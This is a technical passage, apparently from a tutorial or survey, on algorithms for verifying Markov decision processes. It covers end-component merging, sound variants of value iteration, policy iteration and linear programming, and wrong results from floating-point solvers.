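Computing the minimum with the quotient meant for the maximum would remove the waiting action and give 0.5 from $s_0$, so the machine would appear to guarantee a success rate that it does not have.

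With expected rewards, the cost of moving around inside an end component matters as well. Suppose the target is goal or fail, every action except waiting costs 1, and the user asks for the minimum expected cost. The answer from $s_0$ is 1, because $b$ ends the run at once and a run that waits forever counts as infinitely expensive. If waiting also costs 1, the equation is

$$e_0 = \min(1 + 0.7\,e_1 + 0.3\,e_0,\; 1,\; 1 + e_0),$$

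and its only solution is 1. If waiting is free, the last term becomes $e_0$, and every value from 0 to 1 is a solution. Updates that start from zero then stay at zero, so this time the lower estimate gets stuck.

The tool can merge an end component if all its actions have zero cost. Merging one whose actions have nonzero costs would erase those costs, such as the cost of walking from $t_1$ to $t_2$ in the six-state example. Computing the maximum expected cost requires no merging under the convention used here. The graph searches have already identified every state from which some policy can avoid the target with positive probability, and these states have infinite value. Once they are set aside, no end component remains outside the target.

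Long-run average rewards need another construction, since an optimal policy may stay in a MEC forever. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) gives each merged state an extra action called "stay", whose value comes from upper and lower bounds on the average reward available inside that MEC. This reduces the problem to reachability.

### Worst-case running times

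In the bounds below, $n$ is the number of vertices and $m$ the number of edges in a graph whose vertices represent states and actions. Finding all strongly connected components takes time linear in the size of the graph. But the classical MEC algorithm may delete very little in each round, so it can need about $n$ rounds.

Faster methods avoid starting again after each deletion. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) looks for components that no transition leaves, which are already MECs. It removes them, along with the actions that may enter them and any states that then have no actions. A data structure updates the list of components as edges are deleted. The algorithm is randomized, and its expected running time is almost proportional to $m$.

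A symbolic engine stores sets of states as decision diagrams and never handles transitions one by one, so theorists count operations on whole sets, such as finding all predecessors of a set. *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of these operations by using lock-step search. After a deletion, the algorithm starts several searches from states that have lost an edge, advances them in parallel and stops when the first one finishes. This finds small new components without exploring the large ones.

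*Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that instead looks for a separator, a small set of states whose removal breaks a component into smaller pieces. The algorithm needs about $n^{1.5}$ operations and must store about $\sqrt{n}$ sets at once. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1/2, it can reduce storage to about $n^{\epsilon}$ sets by using about $n^{2-\epsilon}$ operations.

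| Algorithm | What the bound counts | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | elementary steps | $nm$ |
| Improved deterministic | elementary steps | $n^2$ or $m^{1.5}$, whichever is smaller |
| Randomised | elementary steps, on average | about $m$ |
| Classical, symbolic | set operations | $n^2$ |
| Lock-step search, symbolic | set operations | $n\sqrt{m}$ |
| Separators, symbolic | set operations | about $n^{1.5}$ |

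For a graph with a million vertices and five million edges, $nm$ is five trillion, while $m^{1.5}$ is about eleven billion. For the same graph, $n^2$ set operations are a thousand times as many as $n^{1.5}$.

### INTERLEAVE

The symbolic algorithm that has performed best in practice does not improve the worst case. *INTERLEAVE* (Bansal and Singh, 2025) starts from the classical symbolic method for finding strongly connected components. That method picks a state $v$ and computes the set $F$ of all states reachable from it, which contains the component of $v$. It then searches the rest of $F$ and the states outside $F$ separately.

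An action that may lead from outside $F$ into $F$ cannot belong to an end component, because no path leads back out of $F$. The classical method keeps such actions until it has found all the components. INTERLEAVE deletes them as soon as it has computed $F$, along with any states this leaves without actions.

In the six-state example, if the search starts at goal, $F$ contains only goal. INTERLEAVE then immediately deletes "try" and never computes the four-state component that the classical method finds and has to split. The benefit depends on the starting state. From $t_1$, every state is reachable, and INTERLEAVE would also find the four-state component first.

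Bansal and Singh implemented the algorithm in Storm and ran it on 368 instances from the *Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set*, with a limit of 240 seconds each. INTERLEAVE solved 168, the classical method 149 and lock-step search 128. On the 149 instances that the classical method solved, INTERLEAVE was 3.81 times as fast on average.

This average is the mean of the individual speedups, so a few extreme cases raise it considerably. On one instance of the `stream` model, the time fell from 141 seconds to 1.5. Without the three largest speedups, the average would be about 2.7. INTERLEAVE was slower than the classical method on 24 instances, including one where it took 212 seconds instead of 93.

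Lock-step search came last despite its better worst-case bound. Bansal and Singh did not run the $n^{1.5}$ algorithm, but they cite a 2023 comparison by Felix Faber in which the classical method was faster than both newer ones. Lock-step search did better in its authors' own tests on a different task, improving on the basic algorithm by around 30% when checking strong fairness requirements.

The benchmark collection may also be an unusual test for these algorithms. Hartmanns and colleagues selected 366 instances from it for their practitioner's guide and report that none has a MEC of several states, apart from targets and dead ends. The timings therefore probably measure mainly how quickly each algorithm finds that there is little to merge.

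### When collapsing costs more than it saves

For their own experiments, Hartmanns and colleagues therefore added models with larger MECs. On several of these, optimistic value iteration, which guarantees a bound on its error, did not terminate without collapsing. For reachability probabilities, ordinary value iteration from below converges to the true value with or without collapsing, so collapsing affects only the speed. For minimum expected rewards, ordinary value iteration without collapsing can converge to a value below the true one if all the actions of an end component have zero reward, as in the waiting example.

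On models without such MECs, searching for them mostly just added running time. On models with them, collapsing generally made mcsta faster but slowed Storm down on several instances. Both tools perform the same transformation, so the difference probably lies in their implementations. When Storm solved models by linear programming instead, collapsing often increased its running time but also let it solve more instances.

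In the same experiments, three methods that should guarantee a bound on their error gave 2, 13 and 12 wrong results on 80 instances in mcsta, and none in Storm. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute the wrong results at least partly to bugs in mcsta's code for collapsing MECs, which they were working to fix.

In *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs*, Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich proved an algorithm for finding MECs correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and derived code from it for mcsta. The new code runs about as fast as the unverified code it replaces. The proof does not cover merging the MECs or the iteration that follows, so mistakes in those steps can still produce wrong results. Kohlen and colleagues report that mcsta's unverified interval iteration for expected rewards, which computes bounds from above and below, diverges on some inputs.

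## Value iteration with a guaranteed error

After the graph searches and the merging of end components, the tool still has to compute the values of the remaining states. Most tools do this by value iteration, which *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls the method of choice because it scales well in practice. For a maximum reachability probability, the algorithm is short:

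1. Set the estimate to 1 for every target state and to 0 for every other state.
2. Put the current estimates into the right-hand side of the Bellman equations to get a new estimate for each state whose value is still unknown.
3. Repeat step 2 until a stopping test succeeds.

After $k$ rounds, the estimates are the step-bounded probabilities described earlier, so they never exceed the true values and approach them as $k$ grows. In the running example, the third round gives $0.7 \cdot 0.7 + 0.3 \cdot 0.57 = 0.661$ for $s_0$.

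The same updates also work from above, if the unknown states start at 1 instead of 0:

| Round | $s_0$ from below | $s_1$ from below | $s_0$ from above | $s_1$ from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.661 | 0.714 | 0.818 | 0.772 |
| value | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

After three rounds, the value of $s_0$ must lie between 0.661 and 0.818. Plain value iteration computes only the lower estimates, so it gives no such interval and requires a different stopping criterion.

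### Why small changes can hide a large error

Value iteration customarily stops when no estimate has changed by more than a tolerance, usually $10^{-6}$, in the last round. Suppose that in any hour a component fails with probability $10^{-7}$, an engineer replaces it with probability $10^{-7}$, and otherwise it keeps running. Failure and replacement are equally likely, so the component fails before its replacement with probability 0.5. But the first update raises the estimate of this probability from 0 to only $10^{-7}$. This change is below the tolerance, so the tool stops and reports $10^{-7}$.

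More generally, let a state return to itself with probability $p$ and reach the target with probability $r$. Round $n$ then adds $r\,p^{n-1}$ to the estimate, and all later rounds together add $p/(1-p)$ times as much. The stopping formula for discounted problems has the same form, with the discount factor in place of $p$. For the component, the remaining error is about five million times the last change. A large model has no single $p$ that the tool could use to calculate the remaining error.

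Measuring the change relative to the estimate does not solve the problem. With a relative tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the iteration for the component stops after about 912,000 rounds and returns 0.083. PRISM can solve self-loops directly, which fixes this example, but a slow cycle may also run through many states.

Plain value iteration approaches the true probability from below, so any error is an underestimate. If the target is a failure, an underestimate of the maximum probability makes the system look safer than it is.

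Wimmer and colleagues had already named the test as a possible source of wrong results. Haddad and Monmege then showed how large the errors can get. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tried a simple example by Haddad and Monmege on three model checkers, and all three failed. On an MDP with 41 states and a correct answer of 0.5, PRISM returned about 0.194 and MRMC returned 0.

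Value iteration did better on ordinary models. Baier, Klein and colleagues also ran PRISM on 294 combinations of a benchmark model and a property, with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The result was off by more than the tolerance in 67 cases, but by more than $10^{-3}$ in only two and by more than $10^{-2}$ in none. Separate work found a larger error in a simplified model of an error handler, which had not been designed to break the test. For this model, value iteration gave 0.329 and the sound method gave 0.687.

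### A hard family of models

Hartmanns and colleagues added a choice of actions to Haddad and Monmege's example. Their model $M_n$ has a start state 0 and two chains of states, $1,\dots,n$ and $-1,\dots,-n$. The end states $n$ and $-n$ loop forever, and the target is $n$.

| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ | move | $1$ with 1/2, $-1$ with 1/2 |
| $i$, for $0<i<n$ | move | $i+1$ with 1/2, $0$ with 1/2 |
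| $-i$, for $0<i<n$ | move | $-(i+1)$ with 1/2, $0$ with 1/2 |
| all of these | jump | $n$ with 1/2, $-n$ with 1/2 |

To maximise the probability of reaching $n$, a policy should move everywhere except in $-(n-1)$, where it should jump. Under this policy, each time the run leaves 0, it ends in $n$ with probability $2\cdot 2^{-n}$, ends in $-n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, and otherwise returns to 0. The maximum is therefore 2/3. By the same argument, the policy that jumps only in $n-1$ gives the minimum, 1/3.

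For $n = 20$, plain value iteration in both Storm and mcsta reports a minimum of 0.247 and a maximum of 0.500. The maximum is wrong because the iteration stops too early. After the first round, every undecided state has the estimate 0.5 because of the jump. The estimate for state 19 then rises by 1/4 in the second round, the estimate for state 18 rises by 1/8 in the third, and so on down the chain. In round 20, only the estimate for state 1 changes, rising by $2^{-20}$. This is less than $10^{-6}$, so an absolute test stops the iteration just before the estimate for state 0 would first rise above 0.5. A relative test allows one more round, but the maximum still rounds to 0.500.

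The wrong minimum depends more on the settings. With an absolute test and the updates described above, the tool would stop after 20 rounds and report about 0.000001. It reports 0.247 when it uses a relative test and also updates in place, as explained below.

Two converging bounds give the right answers for $M_{20}$, but they need roughly 14 million rounds, because each trip from state 0 settles the outcome with a probability of only three in a million. Increasing $n$ by one adds two states and doubles the number of rounds, so the running time of value iteration can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

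### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, computes the lower and upper estimates together. It stops when they differ by less than $2\varepsilon$ in every state and returns their midpoint, which is within $\varepsilon$ of the value. In the running example, this takes 23 rounds for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$.

The test is correct because the Bellman update $B$ preserves order, meaning that larger inputs never produce smaller outputs. The vector $v$ of true values satisfies $B(v) = v$, so if $x \le v \le y$ in every state, then $B(x) \le v \le B(y)$. The two sequences therefore enclose the value in every round, and the bounds hold even if the user interrupts the run early.

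For maximum probabilities, the tool has to collapse end components first, since the upper sequence can otherwise get stuck.

Expected rewards have no obvious upper limit to start from. Baier, Klein and colleagues obtain one by limiting how often a run can visit each state. If, under every policy, a run in state $t$ has a probability of at least $d$ of never returning there, then the expected number of visits to $t$ is at most $1/d$. In the running example, a run in $s_1$ ends at once with probability 0.8, and a run in $s_0$ has a probability of at least $0.7 \cdot 0.8 = 0.56$ of not coming back. The expected number of steps is therefore at most $1/0.8 + 1/0.56 \approx 3.04$, which in this case is the exact maximum. In larger models this starting value is often far too high, and the upper sequence needs many rounds to come down.

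### Sound value iteration

*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) avoids the upper starting value. For each state $s$, the method tracks the probability $g_k(s)$ of reaching the target within $k$ steps and the probability $h_k(s)$ of reaching neither the target nor a state with value 0 within $k$ steps.

Take a Markov chain first. A run that reaches the target after more than $k$ steps must be in some undecided state at step $k$. If the values of all undecided states lie between $\ell$ and $u$, then

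$$g_k(s) + h_k(s)\,\ell \;\le\; v(s) \;\le\; g_k(s) + h_k(s)\,u.$$

The tool finds a suitable $u$ by bounding $V$, the highest value of any undecided state. For the state with this value, the inequality gives $V \le g_k + h_k V$, so $V \le g_k/(1-h_k)$. This state is unknown, so the tool sets $u$ to the largest such ratio over all undecided states and $\ell$ to the smallest. It stops when $h_k(s)\,(u-\ell)$ is less than $2\varepsilon$ for the initial state.

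If the machine always plays $a$, two steps give $g = 0.42$ and $h = 0.44$ for $s_0$, and $g = 0.6$ and $h = 0.2$ for $s_1$. The ratios $g/(1-h)$ are $0.42/0.56$ and $0.6/0.8$. Both equal 0.75, so the method gives the exact value after two rounds.

Sound value iteration is especially fast on cycles with a low probability of exit. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) gives the example of a state that loops with probability 0.98 and reaches the target with probability 0.01. Interval iteration needs about 680 rounds to reach a precision of $10^{-6}$ on this example, compared with one round for sound value iteration.

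In an MDP, the method also chooses the actions that maximise $g_k + h_k u$ for the current $u$, but with a smaller $u$ a different action might be better. It therefore tracks the range of $u$ for which its choices remain optimal, and never lowers $u$ below that range. In the running example, $a$ beats $b$ in the first round as long as $u$ is at least 0.5, so lowering $u$ to 0.75 is safe. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, using the ratio without this limit would give an upper bound of 0.29, which is below the true maximum of 0.5.

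If the undecided states contain an end component, a policy can stay in them forever. Then $h_k$ can remain at 1, which leaves the ratio undefined, so the tool has to collapse end components first. Azeem and colleagues extend the method to models that still contain end components. They need this for stochastic games, in which an opponent makes some of the choices, because states of the same end component can then have different values and so can't be collapsed into one.

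### Optimistic value iteration

Plain value iteration usually gets close to the value but gives no proof that it has. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) adds a proof afterwards. The algorithm runs plain value iteration until the usual stopping test succeeds, then adds a small amount to every estimate and checks whether the result $u$ is an upper bound.

The check is another Bellman update. If $B(u) \le u$ in every state, then $u$ is an upper bound on the value. The estimates from below start at zero, which is at most $u$. Since updates preserve order and $B(u) \le u$, every later estimate is also at most $u$, and so is the value they converge to.

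Suppose the user accepts an error of 0.05 in the running example, which allows an interval of width 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the first phase stops after round 3 with 0.661 for $s_0$ and 0.714 for $s_1$. Adding 0.1 to each gives guessed upper bounds of 0.761 and 0.814. One update changes these to 0.798 and 0.752. Because the number for $s_0$ rose, this update doesn't establish that the guesses are upper bounds. The algorithm keeps the smaller number for each state, 0.761 and 0.752, and updates again. This time neither number rises, so 0.761 is an upper bound for $s_0$, and the value of $s_0$ lies between 0.661 and 0.761.

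A guess based on round 2 would have been 0.67 and 0.8. The second update of this guess would have raised the number for $s_0$ and lowered neither number, showing that the guess was too low. The algorithm would then have returned to plain value iteration with a smaller tolerance and guessed again later.

The 2019 version could in principle run forever. A 2020 version, which introduced the rule of keeping the smaller number, always terminates if the equations have a unique solution. For maximum probabilities in a model with end components, it may still fail to terminate, but any answer it returns is correct. It does terminate on some of these models. If the machine can wait in $s_0$, for example, the algorithm terminates because the guess of 0.761 passes the check.

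| Variant | Source of the upper bound | End components |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | collapse those with zero reward for minimum expected rewards |
| Interval | second sequence from a safe starting value | collapse for maximum probabilities and minimum expected rewards |
| Sound | $g_k$ and $h_k$ | as for interval iteration |
| Optimistic | a guess that passes the check | as for plain; may not terminate for maximum probabilities otherwise |

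### In-place updates and solving components in order

The basic algorithm computes all new estimates from the old ones, so it must store both. The common Gauss-Seidel variant overwrites each estimate immediately and uses the new one to update the remaining states. In the running example, the lower bounds for $s_0$ become 0.5, 0.64 and 0.702 instead of 0.5, 0.57 and 0.661. The bounds remain valid because each new estimate still lies on the correct side of the true value.

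The order in which the tool updates the states can greatly affect the number of rounds. In a chain of 100 states that leads to the target, the tool needs one round if it starts next to the target and works backwards, but 100 if it starts from the other end. In-place updates are hard to implement on decision diagrams, and PRISM offers them only in the engines that store estimates for individual states.

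Topological methods solve the strongly connected components of the model one at a time, beginning with those that lead to no others. The tool has therefore already solved every state to which a component can exit, and it iterates only over the states inside. A component that consists of a single state without a loop needs just one update. This does not help with $M_n$, since all its undecided states form one component.

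Any error in a finished component carries over into the components that lead to it, and with plain value iteration its size is unknown. In the interval version by Baier, Klein and colleagues, the lower and upper sequences use the lower and upper bounds of the finished states, respectively. They prove that if these bounds are everywhere less than $\varepsilon$ apart, the two sequences in the next component also converge to less than $\varepsilon$ apart, so the error does not build up, however many components the model has.

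### Guessing the values of selected states

All the variants so far can need exponentially many updates, even for Markov chains. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number for Markov chains by guessing the values of a few well-chosen states.

To test a guess, the algorithm treats the chosen state as a target with the guessed value, solves the rest of the model and updates the chosen state once. If the result is higher than the guess, the guess was too low, and if it is lower, the guess was too high. In the running example, guessing 0.6 for $s_0$ gives 0.72 for $s_1$, and the update returns 0.684, so the value is above 0.6. Guessing 0.8 returns 0.772, so the value is below 0.8. The next guess is 0.7, and each further guess halves the interval.

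Fixing the value of state 0 in $M_{20}$ removes every cycle, and about 20 rounds then compute the other values exactly. Twenty guesses narrow the interval to a width of $10^{-6}$, so the total is about 400 rounds instead of 14 million.

In a general Markov chain, the algorithm groups the states into levels by their distance from the target. Interval iteration converges quickly if there are few levels. If there are many, some level in the middle third must contain few states, and guessing all of these cuts the number of levels by at least a third. Repeating this leaves at most $\sqrt{|S|}$ levels after at most $9\sqrt{|S|}$ guessed states, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Choosing the states takes almost linear time. For a reachability probability with error $\varepsilon$ and smallest transition probability $\delta$, the number of updates is then at most

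$$\left(\frac{|S|\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\delta}\right)^{O(\sqrt{|S|})}.$$

This grows more slowly than an exponential in $|S|$, but for a million states the exponent is in the thousands, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. In an MDP, the useful levels depend on the optimal policy, which the tool has not yet computed. Whether a similar bound holds for MDPs with polynomial-time preprocessing is still open.

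The practical version guesses fewer states and also works on MDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues implemented it in Storm and compared it with the three sound variants on all 636 instances of the *Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set*. All four methods finished within ten minutes on 474 instances. On 305 of these, they were all very fast or within 10% of one another. Guessing was fastest on 86, where it was on average 1.28 times as fast as sound value iteration, and another method was fastest on the remaining 83. Of the few instances that only some methods solved, guessing solved three and sound value iteration seven. Guessing is therefore a useful addition to the other variants but does not replace them.

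### Absolute and relative error

Reporting a probability "with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$" leaves unclear whether $\varepsilon$ bounds the error and, if so, whether that error is absolute or relative. Plain value iteration uses $\varepsilon$ only as the tolerance of its stopping test, which does not bound the error. Sound variants guarantee that the result differs from the value $v$ by at most $\varepsilon$ (absolute error) or at most $\varepsilon \cdot v$ (relative error).

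When failures are rare, a guarantee on the absolute error can be useless. Suppose that in each hour a device fails with probability $5 \cdot 10^{-10}$, continues with probability 1/2 and otherwise finishes its job safely. The probability that it ever fails is $10^{-9}$. With an absolute error of $10^{-6}$, interval iteration stops after 19 rounds with a lower bound of about $10^{-9}$ and an upper bound of about $1.9 \cdot 10^{-6}$. The midpoint is roughly 950 times the true value but still within the guaranteed error, as an answer of 0 would be. The device easily meets a requirement that allows a failure probability of $10^{-8}$, but these bounds are too wide to prove it.

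With a relative error of $10^{-6}$, the iteration continues until the bounds differ by at most $2 \cdot 10^{-6}$ times the lower bound. This takes 49 rounds and leaves an absolute error of at most $10^{-15}$. The user gets this precision only by asking for the probability of failure. The probability of success is close to 1, so a relative error of $10^{-6}$ in it is an absolute error of about $10^{-6}$.

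For values above 1, the relative criterion is looser than the absolute one. Baier, Klein and colleagues computed an expected number of steps whose exact value is 3267. Interval iteration with a relative tolerance of $10^{-6}$ returned 3267.0016, which is within the permitted error of 0.0033. Plain value iteration with the same tolerance returned 3262.69.

When a result lies close to the limit in the requirement, the upper bound, rather than the midpoint, should be compared with the limit, because only an upper bound below the limit shows that the failure probability stays below it.

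## Policy iteration, linear programming and exact arithmetic

Value iteration converges to the value but in general never reaches it. Policy iteration and linear programming reach it after finitely many steps if the arithmetic is exact. Policy iteration evaluates a sequence of policies, each better than the last. Linear programming turns the Bellman equations into an optimisation problem that general-purpose solvers can handle.

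### Policy iteration

Ronald Howard published policy iteration in 1960. It starts with any memoryless deterministic policy and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the value of every state in the Markov chain that results from the current policy.
2. In each state, use these values to compare the actions, and switch to the best one if it is strictly better than the current one.

The algorithm stops when no state switches.

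Suppose policy iteration starts with action $b$ in the running example. The first evaluation gives 0.5 for $s_0$ and 0.7 for $s_1$. Action $a$ is worth $0.7 \cdot 0.7 + 0.3 \cdot 0.5 = 0.64$, which exceeds 0.5, so $s_0$ switches to $a$. The second evaluation gives 0.75 for both states. Action $b$ is still worth 0.5, so the algorithm stops with the exact maximum.

Each switch raises the value of at least one state and never lowers the value of any, so no policy can occur twice. Since there are finitely many policies, the algorithm terminates. The values of the last policy then solve the Bellman equations. The maximum values are the smallest solution of these equations, so the last policy's values are at least as large. No policy can exceed the maximum, so the last policy attains it.

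Step 2 requires a strictly better action because switching on ties can produce a wrong policy. If the machine can also wait in $s_0$, waiting is worth as much as calibrating under the policy "always $a$", so a tool that switched on ties could choose to wait forever. For minimum probabilities, keeping the current action on a tie can be wrong. Under "always $b$", waiting and $b$ are both worth 0.5, so policy iteration stops there, although waiting forever gives the true minimum of 0. The graph search for states with minimum 0 therefore has to run before policy iteration.

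Most of the computation goes into evaluating the policy, which requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per undecided state. A direct solver, such as LU decomposition, eliminates the unknowns one by one. This is exact apart from rounding, but it can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one that no longer fits in memory. Iterative solvers such as GMRES only multiply the matrix by vectors and stop when they are close to the solution. Value iteration can also solve the system. When Hartmanns and colleagues compared such solvers in Storm, GMRES with a suitable preconditioner was usually the fastest, but it produced several wrong results, while LU decomposition and optimistic value iteration produced none.

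In the worst case, policy iteration takes a number of rounds exponential in the number of states. Researchers had known this since 2010 for models with random transitions, and Zhong and Ye (2026) proved it for models without randomness in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. In their construction, the policy encodes a binary number, and the algorithm counts up through all the numbers before it finds the optimum. A 30-bit counter takes 3,549 states with at most two actions each, and policy iteration then passes through more than a billion policies. The discount factor differs from 1 by less than $4^{-3549}$.

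The exponential behaviour comes from switching all states at once. With Dantzig's rule, policy iteration switches only the state with the largest improvement and then evaluates the policy again. On deterministic models, policy iteration with this rule takes a polynomial number of rounds regardless of the discount factor.

### The linear program

A linear program asks for the numbers that minimise or maximise a weighted sum while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. For the maximum probability of reaching $T$, it has one variable $x_s$ per state and one inequality per action:

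$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \sum_{s} x_s \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_s = 1 && \text{for } s \in T,\\
& x_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'} && \text{for } s \notin T \text{ and every action } a \text{ of } s,\\
& 0 \le x_s \le 1 && \text{for all } s.
\end{aligned}$$

Together, the inequalities for the actions require $B(x) \le x$, the test that optimistic value iteration uses to confirm an upper bound. Every $x$ that satisfies them is therefore an upper bound on the value. The value itself satisfies them, so it has the smallest sum.

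In the running example, goal has the value 1 and fail has 0, which leaves two variables:

$$\text{minimise } x_0 + x_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 \ge 0.7\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_0, \quad x_0 \ge 0.5, \quad x_1 \ge 0.6 + 0.2\,x_0.$$

The first inequality simplifies to $x_0 \ge x_1$. The points that satisfy all the constraints, including the upper bounds of 1, form a triangle with corners $(0.75, 0.75)$, $(1, 0.8)$ and $(1, 1)$. The sum $x_0 + x_1$ is smallest at $(0.75, 0.75)$.

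For minimum probabilities, the linear program maximises the sum and reverses the inequalities for the actions, which gives $(0.5, 0.7)$. A waiting action adds only the trivial inequality $x_0 \ge x_0$ to the program for the maximum, so the tool does not have to collapse end components. For the minimum, the tool must set $x_0$ to 0 before solving the program, which would otherwise return 0.5.

### Simplex and interior-point methods

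A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the region its inequalities allow. The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in the 1940s, moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as the sum improves. A variant, the dual simplex method, moves through points outside the region until it finds one that satisfies all the inequalities. Hartmanns and colleagues note that the dual variant generally suits MDPs better, because their linear programs have more constraints than variables.

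The dual variant is closely related to policy iteration. Each policy corresponds to the point where the inequalities for its chosen actions hold with equality. The slack of an inequality is its left side minus its right side, so a point violates the inequality when the slack is negative.

| Policy | Point $(x_0, x_1)$ | Slack of $a$ | Slack of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always $b$ | $(0.5,\ 0.7)$ | $-0.14$ | $0$ |
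| always $a$ | $(0.75,\ 0.75)$ | $0$ | $0.25$ |

The slack of $-0.14$ is the negative of the improvement, from 0.5 to 0.64, that made policy iteration switch. The dual simplex method repairs the violation by replacing $b$ with $a$ and reaches the optimum in one step. It changes one state at a time, whereas Howard's algorithm changes all of them together.

Interior-point methods avoid the corners and approach the optimum through the inside of the region. They add a penalty that grows without limit near the boundary and then reduce its weight $\mu$ step by step. In the example, they minimise

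$$x_0 + x_1 - \mu\,\bigl(\ln(x_0 - x_1) + \ln(x_0 - 0.5) + \ln(x_1 - 0.6 - 0.2\,x_0)\bigr),$$

if we leave out the upper bounds of 1. For $\mu = 0.1$ the minimum is at $(0.911, 0.828)$, for $\mu = 0.01$ at $(0.764, 0.757)$ and for $\mu = 0.001$ at $(0.7513, 0.7507)$. The sum is never more than $3\mu$ above the optimum, one $\mu$ for each inequality.

This leads to a polynomial bound for two reasons. First, with $m$ inequalities, about $\sqrt{m}$ steps are enough to halve $\mu$, whatever the shape of the region. Second, the coordinates of the corners are fractions whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the input, so the corners cannot be arbitrarily close together. After polynomially many halvings, only one corner remains possible, and the method can round to it. On the family $M_n$ from the previous section, each increase of $n$ by one doubles the number of rounds that value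 iteration needs, while the bound for interior-point methods grows only polynomially.

### Strongly polynomial algorithms

This bound still depends on the probabilities as well as the number of states and actions. If a component fails with probability $10^{-14}$ instead of $10^{-7}$, the model has the same graph but longer numbers, so the bound is higher. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations and comparisons is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions alone. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also require that the intermediate numbers not become too long.

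For any fixed discount factor $\gamma$, such algorithms have existed since 2005, and Howard's policy iteration is one of them. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026) found faster ones in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. Their method solves the model approximately, uses the result to prove that some action cannot be optimal, deletes it and starts again. Comparing against a randomly chosen policy can increase the expected number of actions deleted per round. But the bound for Howard's algorithm is proportional to $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and so do the bounds for all the faster algorithms. These bounds therefore give no guarantee for the undiscounted problems in model checking.

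A strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs would also give one for MDPs. Finding such an algorithm was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of major open problems, and Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI solved the problem on 24 November 2026. The linear program for an MDP has only one variable per state and one inequality per action, so undiscounted reachability probabilities and expected rewards can now be computed in strongly polynomial time too. Kalai also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games with perfect information.

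OpenAI also refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, according to which a short path along the edges connects any two corners of such a region. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this rules out a polynomial simplex method that visits only exact corners. Practical solvers, however, slightly perturb the bounds or costs, and Huiberts and others had already shown that simplex methods with perturbed bounds run in polynomial time.

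The refutation does not apply to policy iteration, because any policy can be made optimal through a short sequence of single switches, at most one per state. Finding such a sequence is difficult, and the November results leave open whether a simple switching rule can do it without discounting. They may also change little for users of model checkers, since the earlier polynomial methods are usually slower than value iteration.

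### Wrong answers from exact methods

Most implementations use floating-point numbers, which store about 16 significant digits, and accept small violations of the equations, so the guarantees of the theory no longer apply. Hartmanns and colleagues ran policy iteration and nine floating-point solvers on $M_n$, where the minimum is 1/3 and the maximum is 2/3, and recorded the largest $n$ at which both results were within 0.01 of the true values.

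| Method or solver, default settings | Largest correct $n$ |
|---|---|
| Gurobi, COPT, CPLEX | 18 |
| Policy iteration in Storm | 20 |
| HiGHS, Mosek | 22 |
| GLPK | 24 |
| Glop | 25 |
| lp_solve | 28 |
| SoPlex | 34 |

Beyond these sizes, they return about 0.5 for both the minimum and the maximum, except that GLPK and Glop at first get only the maximum wrong. $M_{19}$ has only 39 states, so a user would have no reason to suspect an error.

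The number 0.5 comes from a point that satisfies every inequality except one. For the maximum, this point assigns 0.5 to state 0 and to all undecided states of the negative chain, and $0.5 + 2^{-(n-i+1)}$ to state $i$ of the positive chain. Moving from state 0 then has value $0.5 + 2^{-(n+1)}$, so $x_0$ should be at least that large. For $n = 19$, the violation is less than one millionth, but the answer is wrong by 1/6.

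Solvers have a feasibility tolerance, which is the largest violation they accept, and Gurobi's default is $10^{-6}$. Hartmanns and colleagues varied the tolerance for Gurobi and HiGHS and found the same limits for both. The limits are exactly where the violation falls below the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Largest correct $n$ | Violation at this $n$ | Violation at $n+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 12 | $1.2 \cdot 10^{-4}$ | $6.1 \cdot 10^{-5}$ |
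| $10^{-5}$ | 15 | $1.5 \cdot 10^{-5}$ | $7.6 \cdot 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 18 | $1.9 \cdot 10^{-6}$ | $9.5 \cdot 10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | 22 | $1.2 \cdot 10^{-7}$ | $6.0 \cdot 10^{-8}$ |
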